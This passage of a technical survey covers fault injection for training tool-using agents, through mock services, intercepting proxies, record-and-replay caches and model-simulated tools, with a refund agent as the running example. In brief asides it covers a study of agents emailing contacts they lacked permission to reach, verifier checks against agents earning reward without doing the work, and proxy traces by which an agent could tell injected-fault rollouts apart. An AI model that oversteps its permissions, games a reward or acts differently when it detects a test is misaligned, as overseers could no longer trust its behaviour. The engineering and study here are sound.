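    if fault == LOST_REPLY:
        log(fault)
        return NO_REPLY              # refund exists

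    return SUCCESS
```

LOST_REQUEST and LOST_REPLY give the agent the same timeout, but only LOST_REPLY leaves a refund in the database table. The tool that lists refunds reads the same table, so its output is correct in both cases without extra code. One service can therefore supply the mix of timeouts that training needs.

HALF_DONE stops the service after it saves a refund but before it updates the order, so the order still appears as fully paid. An agent that checks only the order will probably refund the customer again, while one that checks the list of refunds will find the first one. A program outside the service can hold back a request or drop a reply, but only code inside the service can interrupt it halfway through. That code can also save a refund and keep it out of the list for the next two lookups, as might happen when a real system is slow to copy data between its servers.

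The hook can also depend on the account's state. For example, it can drop a reply only when enough of the charge remains for a second refund to go through. Faults are logged when they occur, so a fault planned for a request that the service rejects anyway doesn't count as delivered.

### When the mock itself is wrong

The main weakness of a mock service is that its own bugs can look like real answers. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, gives an unusually frank account of this. The study tested whether an agent at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager would email people it had no permission to contact. The sandbox had six simulated tools and a database of 415 invented contacts. During the pilot, it returned wrong results in four ways, none of which produced an error message:

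- A search with syntax the program didn't recognize returned an empty list, so the agent concluded that nobody matched.
- The program ignored misspelled field names, so a search meant to filter the contacts returned all of them.
- Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures, which kept the agent from noticing its own mistakes.
- The database stored contacts in the order the program had created them, so a broad search returned the 50 who best met the rules and never reached the people the agent was not supposed to contact.

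Voroshilov invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another 45. The fourth mistake was the most serious for the study because it made the agent look safer than it was. No failing test revealed it, and Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent.

In training, a mistake like the fourth would create the kind of unfair quiet fault that SSCBench excludes. For example, if the payments service listed only the 50 oldest refunds, an agent that checked the list after a timeout would not see the new one. Nobody would have planned this fault, and it would not appear in any fault log.

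### Testing a mock service

These were ordinary programming mistakes, and Voroshilov could fix them. The repaired sandbox reports its failures, and a script runs fifteen checks before each experiment. Engineers can test a payments mock similarly, by confirming that an unknown field produces an error and that a new refund appears in the next lookup.

The faults and the verifier need tests as well. With LOST_REPLY on, a scripted agent should earn the reward if it checks the refunds, but not if it just retries. Hu and colleagues make similar checks before they accept an environment. Fourteen attempts to gain credit without doing the work must all score zero, and the verifier must reject results that look plausible but are wrong. The verifier, the progress scorer and the reference solutions also share no code, so that a bug in one doesn't carry over to the others.

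This works well against bugs, but such tests only compare the mock with its author's idea of the real service. Abseil's *Larger Testing* points out that the engineer who writes a mock usually didn't write the real component and may be mistaken about how it behaves. The real component may also change without anyone updating the mock. The risk is much smaller when the team that runs a service supplies the fake. A shop could arrange this for its own orders service, but probably not for an outside company's payments service.

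*Fast tests for slow services* recommends a "verified fake", which has to pass the same tests as the real service. Engineers could run these tests every night against the payments company's test environment without sending it much traffic. They could confirm, for instance, that it accepts a second $40 refund on a $120 charge and rejects one that exceeds the remaining balance.

The method works least well for failures, the behavior that matters most here. Engineers can't easily make the real service crash or lose a reply, so they can't run those tests on both versions, and according to the article, a fake's imitation of such errors has to remain unverified. The shared tests can show that the mock handles a normal refund correctly, but engineers must guess how its timeout message is worded and what a half-finished refund leaves behind unless they have examples of real failures to copy.

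## Intercepting proxies

An intercepting proxy spares engineers most of the work of writing a mock service. The service behind the proxy handles requests and stores records as usual, and the proxy changes only the messages between the service and the agent. Engineers point the agent at the proxy and give the proxy the service's address, so neither the agent nor the service needs new code.

### Web pages

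Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, used this method to test agents that work through a web browser. Secure websites encrypt their traffic, so a program in the middle can't normally read or change it. WAREX runs on mitmproxy, an open-source proxy program that solves this by keeping two encrypted connections, one to the browser and one to the website:

1. The browser asks the proxy to connect it to a site, and the proxy replies as if it had done so.
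2. The browser starts an encrypted connection and names the site it wants. The proxy pauses, opens its own encrypted connection to the real site and reads the site's certificate, which proves the site's identity.
3. The proxy generates a matching certificate and signs it with its own authority. The browser accepts it because the engineers have told the sandbox to trust that authority.
4. The proxy decrypts each request, checks it against its rules, encrypts it again and sends it on. The site's response comes back the same way, either unchanged or rewritten.

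Two environment variables are enough to route a Python agent's traffic through the proxy. Agents that control a browser with the Playwright library need one extra setting. Kara and colleagues also tried firewall rules that redirect all of a machine's traffic. These work even when the agent runs in a container, but they require administrator rights and affect every other program on the machine.

A WAREX rule specifies a fault and the requests it applies to. The rule can match an exact address or a pattern, and it can apply the fault to the k-th request, the first k requests, every k-th request or a random selection. These options can produce transient, intermittent and permanent faults.

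The same rule can disrupt an agent more on some sites than on others. Delaying five JavaScript files per task had almost no effect on live websites, which load many such files, but was more disruptive on the simpler sites of two other benchmarks. The number of files may not fully explain the difference, because the agent on the live sites also used browser software that tolerates longer delays.

Network errors cut the success rate of an agent using GPT-4o, now an old model, from 12.4% to 3.7% on the WebArena benchmark. Adding a line to the prompt that advised the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error raised the rate to 7.1%. On a second benchmark, which uses live websites, network errors cut the rate from 42% to 2%, and the same advice brought it back to 41%. On a third benchmark, the advice didn't help with network errors.

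Refreshing is safe on a page that only displays an order. But if the agent has just submitted a refund form, refreshing may submit it again. By the time WAREX rewrites the site's response to the first submission, the site has already processed the submission, so the customer could get two refunds.

### Tool calls

The refund agent calls tools instead of clicking through pages, so it needs a proxy that can parse tool calls. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) describes an early version that wrapped the function that runs each tool inside LangChain, a framework for building agents. It needed no changes to the agent or the tools, but it worked only with LangChain. Its successor, MCP-Injector, intercepts MCP messages, and Iannillo and colleagues used it with three frameworks. It acts as an MCP server to the agent and as an ordinary client to the real server.

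Each call passes through four stages:

- **Observe.** The proxy reads the tool's name and arguments, such as a $40 refund on a particular charge.
- **Decide.** It selects a fault, or none, using the fault profile, any fault still active from earlier calls, and a random number generator with a fixed seed.
- **Act.** It forwards the call, delays it or answers in the server's place. If it forwards the call, it can also alter the reply.
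- **Record.** It writes the result to a log, which trainers can use to separate faulty rollouts from clean ones.

The proxy has to track which faults are active, so each rollout needs its own proxy, or at least its own record in a shared one. Otherwise, a permanent fault that begins in one refund attempt would also affect the other seven in the group.

### Before or after the refund

A fault's effect on the service's state depends on whether the proxy injects it before or after the service receives the request. The table shows this for a single call to the refund tool.

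| What the proxy does | What the agent sees | Refunds at the service |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error, or not at all, without forwarding the request | Error or timeout | None |
| Holds the request for a while, then forwards it | Late reply, or a timeout if the agent stops waiting | None at first, then one |
| Forwards the request and drops the reply | Timeout | One |
| Forwards the request and alters the reply | A reply with a wrong or malformed value | One |

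MCP-Injector creates errors and missing responses before it forwards a call, and wrong or malformed content afterwards, so an error on the refund call always means that no refund exists, while a garbled reply means that one probably does. An agent could learn this pattern and stop checking whether the refund exists.

Engineers can fix this by adding the lost reply, as in the mock service. mitmproxy's *Addon Examples* shows the two places where a script can step in: a request hook that can answer without contacting the server, and a response hook that can edit what the server returned. In pseudocode, the refund faults would look like this:

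```
on_request(call):
    if plan[call] == LOST_REQUEST:
        log(LOST_REQUEST)
        reply with GATEWAY_TIMEOUT       # no refund exists

on_response(call, reply):
    if plan[call] == LOST_REPLY and reply is a success:
        log(LOST_REPLY)
        replace reply with GATEWAY_TIMEOUT   # refund exists
```

The proxy can't see the service save a refund, so the response hook reads the real reply to find out whether the request succeeded.

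The hook should also suit the error. A real payments service rejects a request with an invalid argument or a missing permission before it moves any money, so the proxy should produce these errors in the request hook. A timeout or an internal error can come from either hook.

Holding a request is riskier. Suppose the agent stops waiting after thirty seconds, finds no refund in the list and sends a second request. If the proxy then releases the first one, the customer gets two refunds, $80 in total, even though the agent checked before retrying. This can happen with real services, but it is a fair test only if the agent can prevent the duplicate, for example by attaching the same idempotency key to both requests. Without such a key, the proxy should discard a held request once the agent stops waiting for it. MCP-Injector avoids the problem under its standard settings because its delay is shorter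 than the connection timeout.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives a general condition for when a lost reply leaves the agent without a safe choice. Let h be the history in which the refund went through and h′ the one in which it did not. The tools leave the agent in an ambiguous position if

Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

where Γ is what the agent can observe and A is the set of safe next actions. If the agent has a tool that lists refunds, looking at the list is safe in both histories, so A(h) and A(h′) overlap and the condition does not hold. If the only available actions are to resend the request or declare it finished, no choice is safe in both, and a better model can only guess better. With an idempotency key, resending belongs to both sets too.

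Wang tested three models by dropping replies after the action had taken effect. Over 72 matched pairs of runs, an interface with protections like these reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points compared with a plain one. Trainers should therefore check which tools the agent has before they add lost replies, or they may penalize the agent for a flaw in the interface.

### A proxy that injects nothing

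A proxy could itself change how an agent performs, for example by slowing every call. Iannillo and colleagues checked for this by running the same tasks without the proxy and then with a proxy that passed everything through unchanged. They compared three scores for each of six combinations of framework and model, with 75 pairs of runs per combination. None of the 18 differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

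However, the team couldn't rule out a slight effect from the proxy in one combination, where all three scores were 0.27 to 0.45 points (out of 10) lower with it. Any such effect is small beside the drop of almost five points that the injected faults caused.

The team estimates that the proxy added 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per tool call, compared with 2 to 15 seconds for a typical model turn. The estimate is rough because the average time per task ranged from 22 seconds shorter with the proxy to 7 seconds longer, and a proxy can't plausibly speed an agent up. In a similar control for WAREX, Kara and colleagues found no loss of accuracy and about 10% more time per task. The extra time might matter more over a whole training run than in a single test.

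The mitmproxy examples recommend asynchronous code for slow hooks, such as those that inject delays, so that one waiting request doesn't block the others. Without it, a ten-second delay meant for one rollout could hold up the others that share the proxy.

### Breaking the network instead of the message

Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, argue for injecting faults below the level of a proxy. They study agents that configure computer networks, and compare a raw command line with an interface that accepts a complete service request, checks the result and undoes the change if something fails. A proxy that made operations fail at a fixed rate on both would bypass the protections that the second interface offers. The team therefore injects faults into the underlying machines and connections. These faults include lost packets, slow or dead links, a frozen machine, a restarted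 program, a lock held by another process, and a second program changing the same data. Half-finished and repeated changes then count as results of the experiment rather than injected faults.

For the refund agent, engineers could freeze the payments service's container for forty seconds. If the freeze starts just before the service reads the request, the refund may go through when the container resumes, after the agent has stopped waiting. If it starts after the service issues the refund but before it replies, the refund already exists while the agent waits. In either case, the refund list, the order and the account balance come from the same program, so they reflect what the service did. Freezing the container might also reveal failures that engineers would not have thought to write into a proxy.

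The evidence so far is limited. In the pilot with lost packets and isolated machines, the agent with the raw command line failed in all four runs, and the agent with the safer interface succeeded in all four. The sample is tiny, and Bracciale and colleagues point out that only the command-line agent had to read a damaged network to choose its next command. They report success, cost and damage to other services but don't count repeated or half-finished changes, so the pilot doesn't show how often these arise on their own.

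Low-level faults are also hard to target at a specific step. Network software usually resends a lost packet, so the agent may notice only a short delay. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of a related problem in crash tests, where a crash triggered by a timer hits whatever step is in progress. It recommends interrupting the software at named points instead, including after an external action but before the agent's software receives confirmation of it. A proxy can deliberately cause a fault at that point by dropping the reply. It can also return a well-formed wrong value, which packet loss or a frozen machine is very unlikely to do.

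Proxies seem the better default for training because they let trainers choose which fault each rollout gets. Low-level faults would be more useful for learning what a real failure leaves behind, which engineers can then imitate with a proxy or a mock.

### Changing one response in a recorded run

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) combines a proxy with a recording. The agent first completes a task with its real tools while AgentCheck stores every response. The agent then runs again and gets the stored responses, one of which AgentCheck has changed. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, the call goes to the live tool.

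This design suits debugging because developers can apply a fix and repeat the same fault. With Llama 3.3, the weakest model tested, software that automatically retried failed calls raised the number of timeout scenarios passed from three to all ten. It did not help with outdated data, where the model passed four scenarios before the change and three after. The timeout result wouldn't carry over to refunds, because automatically retrying after a lost reply can refund a customer twice.

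The first run also changes the service. Suppose it issues the $40 refund, and in the second run AgentCheck replaces the stored confirmation with a "permission denied" error. If the agent then lists refunds for the first time, the call goes to the live service and returns the supposedly denied refund. Engineers would have to restore the payments service between runs and make its state match the altered response. Mazumder and Lia recommend the live mode only for read-only or sandboxed servers.

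### What has to stand behind the proxy

All these designs need a working service. Iannillo and colleagues managed to connect 25 of the 28 public MCP servers they tried. Neither the live payments service nor the provider's test environment suits training at scale, so the refund agent would probably need a mock service behind the proxy. In that case, fault hooks inside the mock can do everything the proxy does and more, and the proxy's main advantage is that one program can serve many tools.

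A proxy also has no access to the service's records beyond the messages that pass through it. If it removes the $40 refund from the refund list, the order may still be marked "partly refunded" and the account balance may still be $40 lower. Sometimes this mismatch is useful, because the agent needs evidence to detect a false reply. But if engineers want to imitate a service whose records are out of date but agree with each other, they have to rewrite every related response, and the proxy gradually turns into a mock service.

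Finally, proxies leave traces. MCP-Injector adds a header to the responses it alters so that logging software can identify them. According to mitmproxy's *About Certificates*, the program signs its substitute certificates with its own certificate authority, and applications that accept only particular certificates will reject them. mitmproxy's *Getting Started* gives a web address that shows a special page when traffic passes through the proxy. An agent that sees only the text of a tool's response would miss most of these traces, but one with a command line could find them. If engineers send the clean rollouts through the same proxy, the certificate and the extra delay no longer distinguish the faulty ones. The header would still distinguish them, so engineers should keep it in the log but remove it from the response.

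## Record-and-replay of real services

Engineers who write a mock service have to guess what a real failure looks like. Record-and-replay removes some of the guesswork by reusing the real service's past responses. Each recording is a stored request and its response. During training, the replay software turns each of the agent's calls into a lookup key, usually the tool's name and arguments, and searches the recordings for a match. If it finds one, it returns the stored response without contacting the real service. A call with no match is a cache miss.

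Programmers also test ordinary software this way. VCR.py, a Python library, stores a program's web requests and the responses in a file on the first run, then replays the responses on later runs. By default, it raises an error if the program makes a request that isn't in the file. That rarely matters in a test, because the program usually makes the same requests every time. An agent's requests vary between runs, and an injected fault makes its next request even harder to predict.

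### Services that keep no state

Replay is simplest when a response depends only on the call itself. In *MM-VeriAgent*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to detect misinformation in posts that combine an image with text. Its nine tools, which include a web search and detectors for manipulated images, all take their input from the post. The agent therefore chooses only which tool to run, and the post and the tool's name are enough to look up a recorded result. Before training, another model worked through every post five times with the real tools while the software recorded the results. With only nine possible calls per post, these recordings covered every call the agent made in training, and the time per post fell from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds.

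An agent that writes its own search queries rarely repeats a recorded one word for word, so *MTA-Agent* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) accepts approximate matches. It compares each query with the recorded ones by cosine similarity, on which identical queries score 1. If the closest match scores above 0.75, the agent receives the recorded response to that query. Otherwise, it receives a tool error. Over six benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 36.6% before training, 46.3% after training on recordings and 48.7% after training with live tools. Training on recordings thus gave about four-fifths of the improvement from training with live tools, without search fees.

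Approximate matching works for searches because similar queries often lead to the same useful pages. It would be unsafe for refunds, because two requests to refund $40 can look almost identical but refer to different customers' charges.

### Services with state

*TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file, edits it and reads it again. If the cache key contains only the tool and its arguments, the second read returns the old text. Similarly, an agent that lists refunds, issues a new one and lists them again would get the old list.

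Their cache therefore uses the whole sequence of calls since the start of the rollout as the key. It stores these sequences as a tree, which all rollouts of the same task share. After three refund rollouts, the tree might look like this:

```
find order
├─ refund $40             → success
│  ├─ send email          → sent
│  └─ list refunds        → one refund of $40
└─ list refunds           → no refunds
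```

The two calls that list the refunds are identical, but they are on different branches and have different results.

For each new call, the software finds the longest stored path that matches the rollout's calls from the start. If that path includes the new call, the agent gets the stored result. Otherwise, the software needs a sandbox in the right state to run the call. Suppose a fourth agent finds the order, refunds $40 and then asks for the account balance. The tree contains only the first two calls. If the software saved a snapshot of the sandbox after the refund, it copies the snapshot and runs only the balance lookup. If it didn't, it starts a clean sandbox and runs all three calls. Either way, it adds the balance to the tree as a new branch.

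Snapshots take time and space, so the software keeps one only if running the call takes longer than saving and restoring the sandbox. It would keep one for compiling a large program, but probably not for a refund in a small mock service. Developers can mark the tools that never change anything. The software then ignores calls to those tools when it compares histories, so an agent that lists the refunds before issuing one can share a branch with an agent that issues one without listing them first.

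Kumar and colleagues tested the cache on three kinds of task. On questions about videos, where only two tools change the sandbox, the hit rate averaged 64% and reached about 70%. It averaged 33% on database queries and between 14% and 25% on terminal commands. The terminal tasks had the largest speedup, with the median time per call falling from 18.7 to 2.7 seconds, a factor of 6.9. Too few of these calls hit the cache for replay to explain most of the speedup, which the team attributes mainly to starting sandboxes in advance. Rewards during training were about the same with and without the cache.

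The paper's estimate of the speedup for database queries is too high. A hit was 8.7 times as fast as a real query, and the team multiplies this by the hit rate to get an expected speedup of 2.9 times. But two-thirds of the queries still took 56.6 milliseconds, so the average falls only to about 40 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.4 times.

Injected faults violate this design's assumption that the same calls always leave the sandbox in the same state. Suppose the injector drops the refund request in one rollout and the reply in another. Both agents have made the same calls, and both now list the refunds. If the first agent's empty list is already in the tree, the second agent gets it too, even though its refund went through, and pays the customer twice. Engineers would have to include the fault in the key so that a lost request and a lost reply start different branches, which would lower the hit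 rate.

Shortening the history is risky for a similar reason. *PhGPO* (2026) caches simulated tool responses under a key that includes a truncated history. In a long rollout, such a key might leave out the refund.

### When no recording matches

When a call matches no recording, the replay software can call the real tool, adapt a similar recording or return an error. Li and colleagues call the real tool, which is harmless because their tools only analyze posts. With a payments service, forwarding an unmatched call could issue a real refund. Some replay programs forward such calls unless the user turns this off. A developer in the mitmproxy forum thread *Block or fail all requests not in the replay?* found that unmatched requests were reaching live websites during a replay and needed an extra setting to block them.

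Other systems adapt existing recordings when a call has no match. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, gives a language model the eight most similar recordings and has it write a response. It keeps these responses out of the main cache and logs the unmatched calls so researchers can later make them to the real service.

In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) both adapt recorded responses and return errors. They recorded calls to 993 tools on 240 public MCP servers, chosen partly because they keep no state and need no login. A payments service would meet neither condition. If a call made during training exactly matches a recorded call, the agent receives the recorded response. Otherwise, a language model examines the closest recordings. It returns a recorded response unchanged if the two calls mean the same thing, writes a new response if they differ in a small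 detail such as the file format, and returns an error if they differ in meaning.

The team reports that 78.9% of responses were byte-identical to real ones, but this figure excludes calls that returned an error. Of the 124,765 calls in its evaluations, 51.5% returned a real recorded response, 13.8% one written by the model, and 34.7% an error.

*CacheRL* (Islam, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) almost never returns an error. It looks for an exact match first, then for a recorded call with similar wording, and if both fail it returns any recorded result from the same tool. About 50% of calls matched exactly, 17% got the result of a similar call and 33% got an arbitrary one. For the refund agent, an arbitrary result could be another customer's list of refunds. This would be a quiet fault of the kind SSCBench excludes, since the agent may have no way to discover the mistake.

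The team compensates by changing the reward:

R = α × R_answer + (1 − α) × R_process

R_answer is a language model's score for the final answer. R_process measures the form of the attempt, such as whether the agent used valid tool names and gave an answer. The worst match in a rollout determines α, which is 0.6 for an exact match, 0.3 for a similar call and 0.1 for an arbitrary result. This scheme avoids penalizing the agent for bad data, and removing it lowered performance by 17%. However, an agent that received an arbitrary result earns most of its reward for form, so issuing a double refund would lower its reward only slightly. The experiment is also weak evidence for training on such a cache, because reinforcement learning added little to what the model had already learned from example conversations.

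### A miss is an unplanned fault

An error returned on a miss looks to the agent like a service failure, but no fault profile includes it. The error also tends to be permanent, because the same call will usually miss again however long the agent waits. An agent that meets many such errors may learn that retrying is pointless, which is the wrong lesson for a real timeout. Firefly's error rate of 34.7% is well above the 20% rate at which Dong and colleagues deliberately inject faults.

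Firefly's model still improved, from 28.1% to 41.5% on the team's own test and from 49% to 63% on the retail part of τ²-bench. In an experiment described earlier, a model of similar size learned more slowly when random errors affected 10% of its calls. Firefly's errors depend on what the agent requests, so the agent can learn to avoid them, which may explain the difference.

The agent may also learn to avoid good approaches that nobody recorded. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it is small. In failed attempts, 66.8% of calls differed substantially from the recorded ones, which they take as a sign that the errors fell mostly on mistaken calls. But that figure would also include calls from an agent that took a valid unrecorded path and failed because it got an error. In successful attempts, 13.8% of calls also differed substantially, which is stronger evidence for their view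 because it shows that an agent could leave the recorded path and still succeed.

Trainers should at least log misses separately from injected faults. They can then discard the affected rollouts, or record the missing calls before the next run.

### A refund status that nobody recorded

Suppose engineers record one successful run of the refund task. The agent finds the order, refunds $40, receives a confirmation and emails the customer. In training, the injector replaces the confirmation with a timeout. The agent sensibly requests the list of refunds, but the recording has no response to that request because the agent in the recorded run got its confirmation and had no reason to check.

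None of the three ways to handle a miss solves this:

- If the software returns an error, the agent can only guess whether to send the refund again.
- If it returns the closest recording, the agent may see another customer's refunds, or this customer's list from before the refund, which would prompt a second payment.
- If it asks the live service, the list may show the refund from the day of the recording, as can happen with AgentCheck, and a second request would move real money.

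Recording more runs helps only to a degree, because an agent that can choose among six calls at each step has 6⁵, or 7,776, possible sequences over five steps. Many of these leave the service in the same state, so engineers could instead record each lookup once per state. If every refund on the $120 charge is $40, the service has four states, from no refunds to three, and three kinds of lookup need only twelve recordings. But the replay software then has to track how many refunds the agent has issued, and an agent that refunds $56 reaches a state that nobody recorded. It would be simpler to write a mock service and copy the wording of its responses from the recordings.

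Engineers could also inject the timeout while recording, in a test environment where the refund list works. Another agent would then look up the refund, and the recording would include the response. The recording would cover only the recoveries that agent tried, so an agent that tried a different recovery could still make a request with no recorded response.

A recording also gives the verifier no database in which to count refunds. Firefly avoids this problem by giving the agent questions and comparing its answers with recorded facts. A verifier for the refund task could count only requests, so it would have the same flaw as a strict mock.

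### Which faults suit a recording

A fault is safe to add to a recording if it contains the right response to anything the agent might sensibly do next. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which studies how agents recover from tool errors, describes two recoveries that illustrate this. In one, a lookup of a user's details returned a rate-limit error, and the agent repeated the call successfully. A recording could support this because the retry has the same key as the original call. In the other, an order lookup failed with an error about an unknown field, and the agent got the information through a different tool, but a recording of a clean run might not include a call to that tool.

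The table applies this test to faults in the refund task.

| Fault | Sensible response | Is a recording enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit or short outage on a lookup | Wait and repeat the call | Yes |
| Late response to a lookup | Wait, or repeat the call | Yes |
| Rate limit on the refund call | Wait and repeat, perhaps after checking the refunds | Yes, if it includes the refund list from before the refund |
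| Wrong price in the order | Compare with the order's total | Only if it includes the total from the same moment |
| One lookup tool fails permanently | Use another tool, or report the problem | Only if it includes the other tool |
| Timeout on the refund call | Check the refunds, then decide whether to retry | No, the list must reflect what happened in this rollout |
| Refund saved but order not updated | Compare the order with the refund list | No, for the same reason |

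The last two faults need a working service, either a mock or a simulation that keeps track of the agent's actions.

### Repeating actions instead of responses

A recording can still help with those faults by bringing a working sandbox to the right point. The software repeats the recorded actions to recreate the state they produced, and the agent takes over from there. The same method can restore a sandbox after a training job is interrupted.

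To investigate why agents fail, *ReplayRCA* (2026) repeats every recorded action and checks that each response matches the original byte for byte. It then replaces one action and lets the agent continue. As a control, it also lets the agent continue from the original action, because an agent's later choices vary even when nothing has changed. *StateGuard* (2026) creates training examples for data-analysis agents in a similar way and discards any run that departs from the recording before the planned change. *VERSE* (2026) replays a successful run unmodified and injects a fault only if the run succeeds again.

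For the refund agent, engineers could start eight copies of a mock service, replay the order lookup and the refund request in each, and drop the reply to the refund request. All eight rollouts would then hit the same timeout in the same state. The training update should exclude the replayed steps, since the current model didn't generate them.

This method needs an environment that engineers can reset. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) notes that live services and irreversible actions require isolation or a reproducible emulator. Building an emulator from recordings alone is difficult because they contain the tools' outputs but not the full state behind them. *Trace2Eval* (2026) attempts this for real users' coding sessions. Its software reconstructs the user's files and programs, repeats the recorded calls, compares the results with the originals and repairs any differences.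 A perfect match shows only that the reconstruction is correct for the recorded calls, and a new agent may make different ones, which is more likely after a fault.

### Real failures as raw material

Recordings may be most useful to fault injectors as a source of authentic error messages. Islam and colleagues keep the real errors in their recorded conversations, including rate-limit responses. But Peng and colleagues filter out empty results and responses that contain phrases such as "timeout" or "rate limit exceeded".

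Rejecting error responses makes sense for a cache, because a stored timeout would repeat a temporary failure on every matching call. But engineers who want to inject faults should move the rejected responses into a separate collection instead of deleting them. The injector could then return a real rate-limit message from the payments service when the fault plan requires one. Engineers would need to refresh the collection as the service changes.

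Failures are rare, so the collection of recorded failures may be small. Logs from deployed agents and collections like the error responses Dong and colleagues gathered would be richer sources.

When a service's reply is lost, the agent's client software writes the timeout message, so engineers have to record it on the agent's side, using the same client software as the deployed agent. Recorded errors may contain request IDs and timestamps, which the injector should replace so that thousands of rollouts don't show the same ones.

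A recorded error supplies only the wording, so engineers still have to decide in the mock service whether the refund exists.

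## Service virtualization and simulation by language models

Replay software has no response for a call that nobody recorded. Service virtualization tries to supply one. *Mining Service Behavior for Stateful Service Emulation* (Hossain, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as replacing a real service with an executable model, which engineers write by hand or derive from recorded traffic. A hand-written model is hard to tell from a fake. To derive a model, software infers rules from the traffic, and those rules can produce a response to a request that isn't in the recording. In the newest form of service virtualization, a language model reads a tool's definition and writes the response itself.

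### Rules from a specification or from traffic

In *Enterprise Software Service Emulation*, engineers write a specification of a service's messages, protocol, behavior and states, and a program called Kaluta runs it. Kaluta emulated 10,000 servers on one physical machine.

OpenText Service Virtualization, a commercial product, simulates services from recorded traffic. According to OpenText's *Stateful simulation*, it splits the traffic by client session and stores each session as an ordered "track". During a simulation, it looks for the position in a track where the incoming request fits. If no track matches exactly, it picks the most similar one, whereas plain replay would report a miss. In the refund task, the tracks could supply an empty refund list before the refund and a list with $40 after it. But if the agent acts in an order that no recorded session contains, the most similar track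 may come from a session with different refunds.

Hossain and colleagues try to infer the service's state from recorded messages. In their example of a staff directory, a request to delete Judith's entry fails with "not found", but the same request succeeds after somebody adds the entry. Their software groups the messages by the entry they concern, which separates Judith's history from Gavin's. It then reduces each message to its type, such as "add, success", and merges the sequences into a state machine that determines which type of response should come next. This made responses up to 50% more accurate than those of earlier methods, most of which look only at the incoming request.

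Grouping by charge would let the same method learn that a refund list stays empty until a refund succeeds. It probably wouldn't learn that a $56 refund on a $120 charge leaves $64, because the state machine omits the amounts. Like a recording, it can reproduce only the kinds of failure that occurred in the traffic.

### Simia: a reasoning model as the service

A language model can simulate a service without recorded traffic. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, built a system called Simia in which OpenAI's o4-mini simulates every tool. For each call, o4-mini receives the tool definitions, the expected response format, the conversation so far and one example of a completed task, and it writes the tool's response. In one example, the agent asks for an airline customer's profile, and o4-mini makes up an address and a date of birth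 to go with a reservation mentioned earlier. At the end, o4-mini also reads the history and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

The team compared this with a real environment on OfficeBench, a test of office work with documents, calendars and email. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks that use one application and tested it on tasks that use two or three.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
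|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| With the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| With the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Surprisingly, the imitation did better, which Li, Inan and colleagues attribute to the error messages. The real software returns a short, fixed message when an action fails, while the simulator explained, for example, that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct it. Such explanations help an agent learn to schedule meetings, but they are a drawback for practice with faults, because a real payments service that times out doesn't explain what went wrong. The simulator was also helped by its OfficeBench prompt, which has a place for the task's own data.

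The benefit may be narrow. As a baseline in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with Simia's method. Its score rose from 24 to 38 on the airline part of τ²-bench but fell from 39.9 to 2.0 on the multi-turn part of BFCL. The model may have adapted to τ²-bench's conventions and become worse at following BFCL's.

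### GTM: a small model trained to imitate tools

Simulating every tool call with a reasoning model is expensive, so *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a much smaller simulator with 1.5 billion parameters. Another language model wrote its training examples, which cover more than 20,000 tools in 300 fields. To simulate a new tool, engineers only have to describe it in the prompt.

In the first test, agents learned to answer questions with a web search tool. Their score started at 0.328 and peaked at 0.418 when they trained with GTM and 0.424 when they trained with the real search service. A training step took 105 seconds with GTM and 661 with the real service. GTM answered a single query only about twice as fast (0.48 seconds against 0.92), so much of the difference in step time probably comes from the real service's limit of 40 requests per minute.

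This result depends on having the correct answer to each question, which a trainer may not have. The team supplied these answers during training, and GTM based its search results on them. An agent trained this way presumably gets less practice with searches that find nothing useful.

GTM did worse with a retrieval tool left out of its training data. Agents that trained only with GTM improved until step 40, reaching a score of 0.34, and then collapsed. Ren and colleagues attribute the collapse to accumulated errors. Agents that used GTM for 30 steps and the real tool for the next 70 ended at 0.41, about the same as agents that used the real tool throughout.

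GTM needed further training on real results before it could simulate a third tool, which compiles and times code for graphics processors. Training the agent was 11 times faster with the simulated tool than with the real one. Afterwards, 5% of the agent's programs were correct and at least as fast as the standard version, compared with 8% after training with the real tool.

Ren and colleagues also compared their tool descriptions with more than 39,000 real MCP tools and found an overlap of just over 20%. Most of the real tools without a counterpart were tied to particular platforms, such as Slack or GitHub, and the team considers such tools hard to simulate without access to the underlying system. A payments service seems likely to be hard to simulate for the same reason.

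### "Mock Worlds": making repeated answers agree

A language model may answer the same call differently each time. Suppose two agents look up the lamp order, and the simulator returns a price of $40 to one and $45 to the other. Their rewards may then differ even though they did the same thing, and the training update will treat this as a difference in skill.

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps simulated responses consistent by storing every call and response in a list shared by all rollouts of a task. The simulator's prompt includes the whole list. If a new call means the same as a stored one, the simulator repeats the earlier response. Otherwise, it writes a new response, which is added to the list. A single model call handles both the matching and the response, and the list is short enough for this, averaging about 30 entries.

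The team generated 15,096 tasks with invented tools and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 42.9 across seven tool-use tests run in ordinary coded environments, compared with 31.7 for a model of the same size trained on public math and search tasks. Replacing the 30-billion-parameter simulator with a 235-billion-parameter one brought no improvement. But because the tools were invented, the simulator didn't have to match a real service and only needed to be plausible and consistent.

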